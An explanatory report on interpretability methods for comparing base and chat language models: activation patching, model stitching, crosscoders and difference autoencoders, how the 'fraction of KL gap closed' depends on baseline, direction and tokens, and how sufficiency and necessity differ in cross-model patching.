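# What patching chat-model internals into a base model can and cannot establish causally

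## Base models, chat models and what it means to patch one into the other

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. Developers then train the same network on example conversations and on preferences between replies. This produces a chat model, which follows instructions and responds as the assistant in a dialogue.

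To find out what the further training changed inside the network, researchers can run both models on the same text and, partway through, copy some of one model's internal values into the other. This is called patching. They then measure how far the output has moved toward the chat model's. A large shift may mean that the copied values contained the cause of the chat behaviour, or a good part of it. Whether that conclusion follows depends on details that a phrase like "patching chat into base" leaves open, above all which model processes the copied values afterwards.

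### Layers, positions and the key-value cache

Both models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer outputs one vector for each token position. Each of these vectors is an activation, identified by its layer and position.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of how activations develop. Each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result to it. The activation at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token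 in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Positions exchange information only through attention, a step inside each layer. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each activation. It compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then adds the corresponding values at the query's position, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. Information therefore never moves to an earlier position, so when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information about the text can reach the answer only through the positions that come after the text (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*).

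A model that writes a reply one token at a time does not need to reprocess the prompt at each step, because later tokens cannot alter earlier positions. It stores the keys and values from every layer and position in a key-value cache and reuses them. Earlier tokens influence a new token through these stored vectors, which gives experimenters a second place to intervene. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) have one model write a reply using the cache that another model built from the same prompt.

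### What chat training changes, and why the activations still fit

Chat training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Later stages optimise it for human or AI preferences, for instance by making the preferred of two candidate answers more likely. The conversations follow a template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. These tokens lie between the user's text and the answer, which makes them an obvious target for patching.

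All this training changes the weights, the numbers the layers compute with. It leaves the architecture unchanged, so the chat model has the same number of layers as its base model, activations of the same length and usually the same tokens. The training also takes far less computation than pretraining, which is why Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its effects to be limited in scope. They see this as a reason to study the difference between two models when either model as a whole is too complex to analyze. An influential view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, goes further and holds that chat training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style, in which case the difference should be small enough to find.

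Patching activations from one model into another is only informative if the second model can use them, and networks with separate training histories generally can't use each other's activations. The residual stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate it, adjust every matrix that interacts with it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. So the 500th number in one network's activation need not correspond to the 500th number in another's. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, note that plugging one network directly into another fails even when the two differ only in the order of their neurons. They train a small translation layer between the networks.

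A chat model, by contrast, is trained starting from the base model's weights. The two models' axes were therefore the same at the start, and there is no particular reason fine-tuning would have rotated them. This makes a shared vector space plausible, but Sharma and Trivedi (2026) rightly caution in *Representational Inertia* that a shared space does not guarantee that one model can process the other's activations. Nothing in fine-tuning trains the later layers to do so, so this ability had to be tested.

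Several checks come out well:

- Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, crossed the lower and upper layers of five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and fitted a rotation between the two sets of activations on half of the prompts. On the other half, the effect under study came to 1.609 logits without the rotation and 1.615 with it. A mismatch that one overall rotation could repair would have shown up as a larger change.
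- *Gemma Scope* (2024) offers evidence from sparse autoencoders, learned dictionaries that rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions. Each direction is a latent and, ideally, stands for one concept. Dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, rebuilt the activations of the instruction-tuned version so well that its prediction loss rose almost as little as with dictionaries made for that version.
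- Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another without any translation, and verified both that the activations had a similar geometry and that the joined models still predicted ordinary text.

The two models' coordinates do not match exactly. Minder and colleagues observed larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base version, so the two models can share a direction but differ in how far activations lie along it. A test for one overall rotation also cannot rule out smaller shifts in what particular directions do. Still, the coordinates match well enough that researchers can swap activations between the models without a translation map and, in many cases, get coherent output.

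### Patching and stitching

Patching began as a method for studying a single model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) traces the technique to Vig and colleagues (2020) and Meng and colleagues (2022), and describes it as three runs. The experimenter first runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt that names the Colosseum instead. The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", the overwritten activation matters for the answer.

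The experimenter can choose how much to overwrite. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list options ranging from the whole residual stream at one layer and position down to the output of a single attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel within a layer), a single neuron or a single latent. A patch of any size is an intervention in the sense used in causal inference, because the experimenter sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run from there. Laubrock stresses that neural networks are convenient for this because experimenters can record and replace every internal state, and repeat the same computation with and without the change.

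Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, extended patching to pairs of models. They kept the input fixed and copied the outputs of chosen attention heads from fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B into Llama-7B itself. The patching worked, which they found interesting because the fine-tuned models could have encoded the information in quite different directions. *Weight Patching* (2026) also distinguishes the older method, which uses clean and corrupted prompts, from the version with two models and one input.

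Within one model, the choice of prompts controls what the patch carries. If one prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and the other mentions the Colosseum, the two runs differ in the landmark, while the language and the type of question stay the same. Patching between a base model and a chat model doesn't offer this control. The two runs differ in whatever chat training changed about the processing of the text, and a patch of the full activation carries all of those differences together.

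In this report, the donor is the model that supplies the patched values, and the receiver is the model whose run the experimenter alters. The reading layers are the layers above the patch, which turn it into an output. A hybrid run is any forward pass (running a text through the layers once) in which each model supplies part of the computation.

The other precursor is model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015 for image networks. It joins the bottom layers of one network to the top layers of another. For a base model and its chat model, stitching is a special case of patching. If the patch replaces the full residual stream after layer 13 at every position, layer 14 receives nothing from the receiver's own first 13 layers. The run is then identical to that of a network with the donor's weights up to layer 13 and the receiver's weights above. Zhou preserves this equivalence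 by recomputing the upper layers' keys and values from the patched activations, without reusing any from an earlier cache.

Swapping the key-value cache splits the computation between the two models by position, whereas stitching splits it by layer. The experimenter replaces the receiver's cached keys and values at chosen positions with the donor's, at every layer. The receiver's weights are then used only to compute the positions that follow.

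### Measuring how far the output has moved

Each run ends in a probability distribution over the next token, and the common way to compare two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For every possible token one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, and then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the token's probability under the first distribution:

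KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The result is zero when the distributions agree on every token and positive otherwise. It grows quickly when P puts weight on tokens that are very unlikely under Q.

The divergence between two distributions depends on which one comes first. For example, if a chat model gives the two tokens in a vocabulary probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a hybrid run gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.51 with the hybrid run first and 0.37 with the chat model first (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms). Minder and colleagues put the hybrid run first, whereas Zhang and Nanda, in their formula for patching within one model, put the clean reference run first. Divergences from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even when the models and texts are the same.

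### Who supplies which part

At least four arrangements go by the name of patching between models, and they differ in who does what.

| Arrangement | Lower layers | Patch | Reading layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat activations read by base layers | Base | Some or all of the chat model's activations | Base |
| Base activations with chat latents added, read by chat layers | Base | Selected chat latents | Chat |
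| Base activations read by chat layers | Base | The complete base activation at every position | Chat |
| Exchange at selected positions | Donor at those positions, receiver elsewhere | The donor's activations at those positions | Receiver |

In the first arrangement, the base model produces the output. The head-by-head experiment of Prakash and colleagues uses this arrangement, with fine-tuned models instead of chat models as donors. When the patch covers the full residual stream, the chat model also supplies the lower layers' computation, and only the layers that read the patched activations still belong to the base model. Sharma and Trivedi mainly use the third arrangement. They feed the base model's activations into the later layers of the fine-tuned model, repeat the replacement at every new token during generation, and check whether the old behaviour returns.

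Patching at selected positions can run in either direction, so the output may come from the base model or the chat model. Laubrock separates the tokens of the text being judged from the instruction before it and the question after it, and swaps each group on its own. Loos and Eberle run similar experiments with the cache, transferring it for the prompt without its last token, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and reply together. Their "base" model has already had instruction training, and they trace a narrow habit acquired later, such as always answering in German.

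The best-known "base into chat" measurement, by Minder and colleagues, uses the second arrangement. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, the middle of Gemma 2 2B, added chat latents to it, and passed the sum through the remaining layers of the chat model. The receiver is the chat model, so the measurement doesn't show a base model turning into an assistant, as the label might suggest. Even with no latents added, the run differs from a run of the base model, because its upper half contains all the changes that chat training made there. The latents also depend on a run of the chat model, since the dictionary computes how active each one is from the activations of both models.

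A hybrid run uses chat layers on top, so a base model that received the same patch might behave differently. The experimenter knows that the patch caused the change in the hybrid run because nothing else was changed. But in ordinary use, the chat model never receives a base activation with latents added to it. It is therefore unclear what we can infer about the causes of the chat model's own behaviour when a patch makes a hybrid run behave like it.

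Sharma and Trivedi face a similar problem when patching in the opposite direction, from a base model into a fine-tuned one. When base activations at some layer restore the fine-tuned model's old behaviour, training may have changed only the layers up to that point. It may also have changed the later layers, but in ways that cannot override the activations they receive. The hybrid run produces the same output in both cases.

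## What the fraction of the KL gap closed measures

The fraction of the KL gap closed compares how far a baseline run's output diverges from the chat model's output with and without the patch.

fraction closed = 1 − KL(patched run ‖ chat) / KL(baseline run ‖ chat)

A patch scores 0 if it has no effect, 1 (or 100%) if it reproduces the chat model's probabilities exactly, and below 0 if it pushes the output further from them. Calculating the score requires choosing which run counts as the baseline, which distribution comes first in the KL, which tokens enter the average, and who writes the text. The Gemma 2 2B experiment of Minder and colleagues involves all four choices.

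### One dictionary for two models

Minder and colleagues wanted to find the concepts that chat training had added to the model. They used a crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. An ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations of one model. A crosscoder takes in the base activation and the chat activation for the same token together, and computes a single list of numbers saying how active each latent is. Nearly all of these numbers are zero. From this one list it rebuilds both activations, but every latent has two vectors, one for each model:

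base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ(base) + constant

chat activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat) + constant

fⱼ is the activity of latent j, and the two d's are its vectors, one for each model. Each model has its own reconstruction error, which is the part the sum doesn't capture. The crosscoders in the main experiment had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on a typical token. They were trained on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat.

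If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base vector has nothing to reconstruct, so it should shrink toward zero. Minder and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of each latent's base and chat vectors, following Lindsey and colleagues. They called a latent chat-only when its base vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

A short base vector turned out to be poor evidence. The first crosscoder used an L1 penalty, which charges for each latent in proportion to its activity times the combined length of its two vectors. It produced 3,176 chat-only latents, many of them hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues traced the problem to two side effects of the penalty:

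- In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. The penalty can make it cheaper to cut the base vector to zero and leave the concept in the base model's reconstruction error.
- In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept twice, with a chat-only latent for the chat model and other latents for the base model. The penalty for this can be exactly the same as for a single shared latent, so training has no reason to prefer the shared one.

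To detect both, they developed latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat vector and asks how large a multiple of it best explains the activations of each model. For a given model with activations h, this means finding the number β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖ β · fⱼ(xᵢ) · dⱼ(chat) − h(xᵢ) ‖²

over many inputs xᵢ. In a simplified case where a concept is either present at a fixed strength or absent, β equals that strength times the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active. Dividing the base model's β by the chat model's gives a ratio near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models share equally. Computing the ratio separately on the reconstructions and on the errors shows which of the two side effects is responsible.

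Of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only latents, 2,132 (two thirds) had a ratio above 0.6, meaning they were substantially present in the base model. A second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which has no penalty on vector length and keeps the most active latents across a batch of texts, up to a fixed average number per text. It produced only 134 chat-only latents, one of which had a ratio above 0.6. The pattern held for four other model pairs, including two Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. The share of false chat-only latents (or their equivalent in narrower fine-tuning) ranged from 49.5% to 98.3% with L1 and from 0% to 13.4% with BatchTopK.

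Others have had similar problems. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) calls the comparison of vector lengths noisy, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) avoids relying on it by dividing the latents between the models in advance.

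The 134 BatchTopK latents were much easier to interpret. They included latents for false statements by the user, requests to summarise, personal questions to the model, and several distinct triggers for refusal. Minder and colleagues also added the latent for harmful requests to the chat model's activations while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?" The model first refused on grounds of complexity and safety, then gave general information.

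Latent scaling cannot show whether chat training created a concept or only changed when the model uses an existing one, and Minder and colleagues list this as a significant limitation of crosscoders. A latent can therefore pass every test for chat-specificity even though the base model has the same concept and uses it on other texts.

### Building the hybrid activation

A latent may be specific to the chat model and still have little influence on what the model writes. To measure influence, Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same conversation and built a hybrid activation at layer 13. For a chosen set S of latents, an early version of their paper defines it as follows:

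hybrid activation = base activation + Σ over j in S of fⱼ · ( dⱼ(chat) − dⱼ(base) )

The patch replaces each chosen latent's base contribution with its chat contribution. The chat model's remaining layers then process the result, and the experimenters compute KL(hybrid ‖ chat) for the next token.

Three reference conditions frame the measurements:

| Condition | Activation that the chat layers read |
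|---|---|
| None | The base activation, unchanged |
| All | The chat model's reconstruction plus the base model's reconstruction error |
| Error | The base model's reconstruction plus the chat model's reconstruction error |

The crosscoder reconstructs part of the difference between the chat and base activations and misses the rest. All adds the reconstructed part to the base activation, and Error adds the missed part. Adding both would give exactly the chat activation and close the KL gap completely.

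The paper describes the patch inconsistently. In the current version, the general formula adds the chat contributions without subtracting the base ones. If that formula applied to All, the activation would contain both models' reconstructions, and everything the models share would appear roughly twice. The table's expression for All subtracts the base reconstruction. The appendix does not resolve the conflict, but a later post by three of the same researchers, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), gives explicit expressions for All and Error, and both agree with the table.

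For smaller sets of latents, the question is still partly open. The subtraction hardly matters for true chat-only latents, because their base vectors are close to zero. But to compare the two crosscoders on equal terms, Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder with the shortest base vectors relative to their chat vectors. Only 134 of these meet the chat-only cut-off. The other 3,042 have base vectors more than a fifth as long as their chat vectors, so the subtraction noticeably changes the patched activations.

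### What the experiment found

The main test used 512 conversations, with user requests from an existing dataset and responses from the chat model. Minder and colleagues averaged the divergence over full responses and, separately, over tokens 2 to 10 of each response. They left out the first token because one of their patches supplies the chat model's own activation at the position that predicts it, which would have automatically brought that token's divergence almost to zero.

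The two models differ most at the start of a response. The early version of the paper gives a divergence of 1.69 on the nine early tokens and 0.482 over full responses. Replacing all latents closed 78% of the gap on the early tokens and 59% over full responses.

Minder and colleagues then split the 3,176 latents into a more chat-specific half and a less chat-specific half. On the early tokens, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half only 6%. Comparing vector lengths was enough to find the influential latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not in the L1 crosscoder, where latent scaling succeeded. This fits the diagnosis of decoupling. If the base activation already contains a concept under another latent, adding the supposedly chat-only version supplies little that was missing and may even overstate the concept.

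The Error condition is harder to reconcile with the idea that the crosscoder had captured the difference between the models. Over full responses, patching in only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the KL gap than patching in everything it had reconstructed. The crosscoder explained about 88% of the variance in held-out activations, so the errors were a small part of the activations, yet they had a large effect on the output. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the errors still contain much of the information about chat behaviour.

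They also tried a patch that doesn't depend on the dictionary. For 40% of the chat-only latents, most of the activity was on the chat template's special tokens, so they supplied the complete chat activation at those tokens and left the base activation in place everywhere else. This reduced the divergence from 0.482 to 0.239 over full responses and from 1.69 to 0.507 on the early tokens, closing about 50% and 70% of the gap. By their comparison, this patch did at least as well as patching the more chat-specific half of the latents. But the template patch copies everything at a few positions, while the latent patch copies a few thousand selected directions wherever they are active.

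### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A crosscoder inherently favors concepts that both models share. Minder and colleagues give the example of a latent that reduces the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. The crosscoder will favor it over a latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in the chat model and by nothing in the base model, even though only the second captures a difference between the models. Because only about 100 latents are active per token, the crosscoder can leave out chat-specific concepts.

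The alternative is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares the two designs. In a model whose activations have 960 numbers, the crosscoder receives both activations joined into a list of 1,920, while the difference autoencoder receives and rebuilds only the 960 differences. The subtraction has already removed anything that both models represent identically.

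Dumas and colleagues compared the designs on Gemma 2 2B with the same kind of hybrid run:

| Method | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by the error |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference autoencoder | 88% | 30% |

The difference autoencoder also did better when restricted to latents with a latent-scaling ratio below 0.3 or 0.6, closing between 40% and 60% of the gap, while the crosscoder closed 10% to 20%. The autoencoder had many more latents below those thresholds, which could have explained its advantage, so Dumas and colleagues trained a small version with 2,304 latents in total. That version still closed 37% of the gap with latents below 0.3, 55% with latents below 0.6, and 82% with all of them.

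The small version reached these figures while explaining only 76% of the variance in the activation difference. Dumas and colleagues suspect that part of this difference is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, and that the autoencoder does not reconstruct it. In concurrent work, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (*SAE on activation differences*, 2025) also found this kind of autoencoder valuable for studying what changed in fine-tuning.

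These results are convincing as a comparison of methods, but a figure like 88% is harder to interpret on its own. A small example helps to show why.

### A worked example

Suppose a user has asked a question and the model can continue with one of three tokens. The first begins an answer, the second begins another question, and the third ends the text. The chat model, the baseline run and a patched run give them these probabilities:

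| Run | Begin an answer | Begin another question | End the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Patched | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With the hybrid run first, as Minder and colleagues have it, the baseline's divergence is

0.10 · ln(0.10/0.90) + 0.60 · ln(0.60/0.08) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.02) ≈ 1.80

and the patched run's is

0.45 · ln(0.45/0.90) + 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.08) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.02) ≈ 0.65

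The patch closes 1 − 0.65/1.80, or about 64%, of the gap, but the most likely token is still the one that begins another question. If the model always output its most likely token, it would begin another question with or without the patch.

With the chat model first, the divergence falls from 1.76 to 0.46, so the same patch closes about 74% of the gap. The two directions are sensitive to different errors. KL(hybrid ‖ chat) rises sharply when the hybrid run puts weight on tokens that are very unlikely under the chat model, but it rises little when the hybrid run omits some of the chat model's alternatives. A run that gave the answer token a probability of 1 would have a divergence of only 0.11 in this direction, but an infinite divergence in the other, because the chat model gives some probability to tokens that this run gives none.

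Other measures are symmetric, so they don't require choosing a direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), which patches attention heads, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average, and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. By this measure the example patch closes 66% of the gap.

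*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read bar charts, measures recovery using the margin between two specific answers, which is the log-probability of one minus that of the other. The recovered fraction is the change in margin produced by the patch, divided by the difference in margin between the two reference runs. In the example, with the first two tokens as the competing answers, the margin is −1.79 in the baseline, −0.11 in the patched run and 2.42 in the chat model, so the patch recovers 40%.

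So the same output counts as 40%, 64%, 66% or 74% recovery depending on the metric, and none of these figures is a mistake. The margin compares only two answers and ignores the third token, where the patched run has improved a great deal, while the divergences include all three tokens.

Two patches can also close the same fraction of the gap but behave differently enough that a user would notice immediately. Suppose a second patch yields probabilities of 0.61, 0.07 and 0.32. It also closes 64% of the gap when the hybrid run comes first in the KL divergence. This run usually begins an answer, as the chat model does, but it ends the text even more often than the baseline did.

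### The baseline already contains chat layers

In the Gemma experiments, the None condition scores 0%, so the calculation does not use the base model's own output. The fraction excludes whatever the chat layers contribute without a patch.

Suppose that the base model in the example, running entirely on its own layers, gives probabilities of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. Its divergence from the chat model is then 2.19. Running chat layers on its activations lowers this to 1.80, and adding the patch lowers it to 0.65. Measured from the base model, the two changes together close 70% of the gap, of which the chat layers account for 18 percentage points. Measured from the None condition, which has the chat layers but no patch, the patch closes 64%. Both figures are correct, but the 64% does not measure progress from the base model to the chat model, because its starting point already includes the effect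 of the chat layers.

The None condition could also be further from the chat model than the base model is. If the chat layers process pure base activations poorly, the baseline divergence will include some error caused by the mismatch. A patch that makes the activation easier for those layers to process would then score well for reducing that error. Comparing the None condition with the base model's own output on the same texts would show how much of the gap existed before the experimenters joined the two models.

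Minder and colleagues' baseline is sensible for comparing sets of latents at layer 13. Because the upper layers are held fixed, any difference between two scores comes from the activations at that layer. However, the scores cannot be used to measure how much of the total difference between the models lies at or below layer 13.

### Which tokens count, and who wrote them

The fraction is usually a ratio of two averages, so positions with a large divergence dominate it. For example, a ten-token response might have a baseline divergence of 4.0 at the first token and 0.1 at each of the others. A patch that eliminates the divergence at the first token and leaves the other nine predictions unchanged closes 82% of the gap. Calculating the fraction for each token and then averaging would give 10%.

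The imbalance is milder in real responses. With the averages from the Gemma experiment, nine early tokens would account for about 16% of the total divergence in a 200-token response, although they make up less than 5% of its length. Reporting early tokens separately, as Minder and colleagues do, is therefore informative. The 78% for early tokens and the 59% for full responses measure different things, and neither is more "true" than the other.

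The early tokens matter because whether a model answers or refuses often depends on its first few words. But an average over nine tokens also includes many predictions unrelated to that decision, such as how to spell the rest of a word, and a full-response average includes far more.

The text comes from the chat model. At each position, the hybrid run receives the conversation up to that point and predicts the next token. The experimenters record the prediction, then continue with the chat model's actual token, even if the hybrid run favored a different one. This method, called teacher forcing, controls the comparison by giving every run the same contexts, and the models don't have to generate any text during the test.

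Teacher forcing also keeps the patched run's errors out of the text that later predictions are based on. In the worked example, the patched run would most likely begin another question. If it continued from its own output, it would write a list of questions, and its later output might have nothing in common with the chat model's. Under teacher forcing, the next position follows the chat model's answer whatever the patched run predicted, so its next prediction can still match the chat model's.

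Language models, including base models, tend to continue a document in the style in which it began. After fifty tokens of a courteous, well-structured answer, the base model is likely to predict more of the same. This is probably one reason the divergence is so much lower over full responses than on the early tokens, although the experiment does not isolate this effect. The gap that remains late in a response therefore measures how differently the two models continue an assistant's answer, not whether the base model would have started one.

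Minder and colleagues repeated the test for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of conversations in which other models wrote the replies. The results were qualitatively similar, so the ranking does not seem to depend on Gemma having written the text. However, the hybrid run was still conditioned on text an assistant had written. Loos and Eberle also use teacher-forced text and score closeness with both models as reference points. They caution that such a score need not correspond to the behaviour a model expresses.

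Letting the hybrid run generate its own responses would show whether it behaves like the chat model. This requires a separate measure of behaviour, such as counting refusals or having judges assess whether each reply answers the question. A 20% rise in the rate of answered questions would be easier to interpret than a 20% change in average KL, but it would miss finer differences in wording that affect the KL.

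### Why the fractions can add up to more than 100%

Patching in the crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the KL gap, and patching in its error also closed 60%. For the difference autoencoder, the reconstruction closed 88% and the error 30%. In each case, the reconstruction and error add up to the full activation difference, but the fractions add up to about 120%. The fractions therefore can't be shares of the cause, because those would add up to 100%.

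Part of the explanation is the shape of the KL divergence, which flattens out as two distributions approach each other. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the baseline gives them 0.5 each. To match the chat model, the difference between the two tokens' logits has to grow by ln 9, or about 2.20. A patch that supplies half of this, 1.10, changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25 and reduces the divergence from 0.51 to 0.09, closing 82% of the gap.

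A second patch that supplies the other half would also close 82% of the gap when applied alone. Together the two patches supply the whole change and so close 100%, but their separate scores add up to 164%. Each patch applied alone covers the first part of the change, where the KL falls most steeply, but only one of them can cover that part when they are combined.

The total can also fall below 100%. Suppose the first patch overshoots by raising the logit difference by 3.30, and the second lowers it by 1.10 to correct this. Applied to the baseline on its own, the second patch moves the output away from the chat model and gets a negative score, yet it is needed to match the chat model exactly. For small gaps, the scores of two complementary patches add up to more than 100% when the patches push the output in broadly the same direction, exactly 100% when their effects are independent, and less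 than 100% when they partly oppose each other.

In this example, each patch shifts the logits by a fixed amount, whatever other patches are present. In a transformer, two patches together may also cause a response in later layers that neither causes alone. Such interactions are another reason why fractions do not add.

Dumas and colleagues conclude from the tie at 60% that the crosscoder's error contains as much information relevant to behaviour as its reconstruction. This is right in the sense that the two patches have equal effects under the same test, but it does not follow that each contains half of the relevant information, or 60% of it. Nor does a score of 88% necessarily mean that only 12% of the change is missing. In the two-token example, a patch that closes 82% of the gap still lacks half of the required shift.

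### What a ranking needs

Minder and colleagues infer that if patching one set of latents leaves a lower divergence than patching another, the first set is more important for the chat model's behaviour. This is well supported as a claim about next-token predictions in this particular hybrid run. Patching the more chat-specific half of the latents closed 50% of the KL gap, compared with 6% for the other half, using the same models, layer, texts, tokens, baseline and direction of KL. A difference that large is unlikely to be an artefact of the scale.

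Comparisons across papers rarely meet these conditions. A patch that closes 70% of the gap in a study of early tokens may be weaker than one that closes 50% over full responses, and a score relative to the base model's own output uses a different baseline. To make such results comparable, researchers would have to report the divergences as well as the fraction, and specify the direction and the set of tokens. For the template patch, the paper gives the divergences 0.239 and 0.507, so readers can calculate the fractions and see how they depend on the baseline.

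Even within one set-up, the choice of measure can determine which of two closely matched patches looks better. In the worked example, both patches close 64% of the KL gap when the hybrid run is the first argument of the KL. When the chat model is the first argument, the patch that usually begins an answer closes 83% and the other closes 74%. That patch also recovers 94% of the margin between answering and asking another question, while the other recovers 40%. A small lead in one measure is therefore weak evidence that one patch is better. The evidence is much stronger if the lead holds in both directions of KL and in the text the hybrid run generates freely.

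Patches that copy more also have an advantage that has little to do with how well the experimenters chose what to copy. Dumas and colleagues checked for this with a small autoencoder of 2,304 latents, and this check makes their ranking of the methods considerably more credible than the 88% alone would.

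## Sufficiency and necessity in patches between models

If patching chat-model values into the base model closes much of the KL gap, those values are sufficient to move an output toward the chat model's. The patch doesn't show whether they are also necessary, meaning that the chat model depends on them when it runs normally. Researchers test necessity by patching in the opposite direction, from the base model into the chat model.

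### What the two terms are relative to

A patch is sufficient for a behaviour if it produces that behaviour in a receiver that would otherwise lack it. A component is necessary if removing it makes the chat model lose the behaviour. Both definitions require a stated receiver, set of inputs and measure, because changing any of them can change the answer.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, says a successful patch means that the activation was sufficient to produce the behaviour "in the target context", which makes the receiver part of the definition. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested. The conclusion depends just as much on how the behaviour is measured. In the exploratory blog post *function vectors as a model diffing tool*, adding one direction to a safe model erased its preference for safe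 answers to multiple-choice medical questions, yet 9 of its 15 written answers were still safe.

Within one model, removing a component can mean setting its output to zero or to its average value. Between two models, the natural choice is to reset the output to the base model's value, which is a narrower test. For example, a chat model may rely on an attention head that tracks the language of the prompt, and write nonsense without it. But if the same head in the base model has the same output, resetting it changes nothing. The test therefore shows only whether the behaviour depends on what chat training changed in the component.

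So to test sufficiency, the experimenter copies chat values into the base model and checks whether the behaviour appears. To test necessity, the experimenter copies base values into the chat model and checks whether it disappears. If the measure is how often a behaviour occurs, each test gives a share of the difference between the two models:

share installed = (rate in patched base − rate in base) / (rate in chat − rate in base)

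share removed = (rate in chat − rate in patched chat) / (rate in chat − rate in base)

Suppose a base model refuses 5% of harmful requests and its chat model refuses 95%. If patching the chat model's values into the base model raises its refusal rate to 77%, the patch produces 80% of the difference between the models. If patching base values into the same place in the chat model lowers its rate only to 86%, that patch removes 10% of the difference. The chat values at that place are then largely sufficient for the difference in refusal but hardly necessary for it.

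### Two toy circuits

Suppose chat training changed only two parts of a model, A and B, and the model now refuses harmful requests. The parts could be redundant, so that each can detect harmful requests and trigger a refusal on its own. Or they could have to work together, with A detecting harmful requests and B turning the detection into a refusal.

| Run | Source of A | Source of B | Redundant parts | Cooperating parts |
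|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base | Base | Complies | Complies |
| Base model with chat values for A | Chat | Base | Refuses | Complies |
| Chat model with base values for A | Base | Chat | Refuses | Complies |
| Chat model | Chat | Chat | Refuses | Refuses |

Suppose two parts of a chat model, A and B, contribute to refusal. If they are redundant, each is sufficient because installing it alone makes the base model refuse, but neither is necessary because the chat model still refuses without it. If they cooperate, each is necessary because the chat model stops refusing without it, but neither is sufficient because installing it alone doesn't make the base model refuse. A researcher who only installs parts in the base model one at a time will therefore miss both cooperating parts, and one who only removes parts from the chat model one at a time will miss both redundant parts.

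The two tests are also closely related. A chat model with base values for A is the same as a base model with chat values for B, so removing A tests whether B is sufficient by itself. A is necessary exactly when B is not sufficient. In a real model, B is everything that chat training changed outside the patch, which is usually far more than the patch contains. If the behaviour survives the removal of A, we can conclude only that the other changes can produce it.

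### The same tests within one model

Heimersheim and Nanda describe tests of sufficiency and necessity within a single model, where a clean and a corrupted prompt take the place of the chat and base models. In denoising, the experimenter copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the experimenter copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test which clean activations are necessary to maintain it. They use AND and OR gates to show that neither result implies the other.

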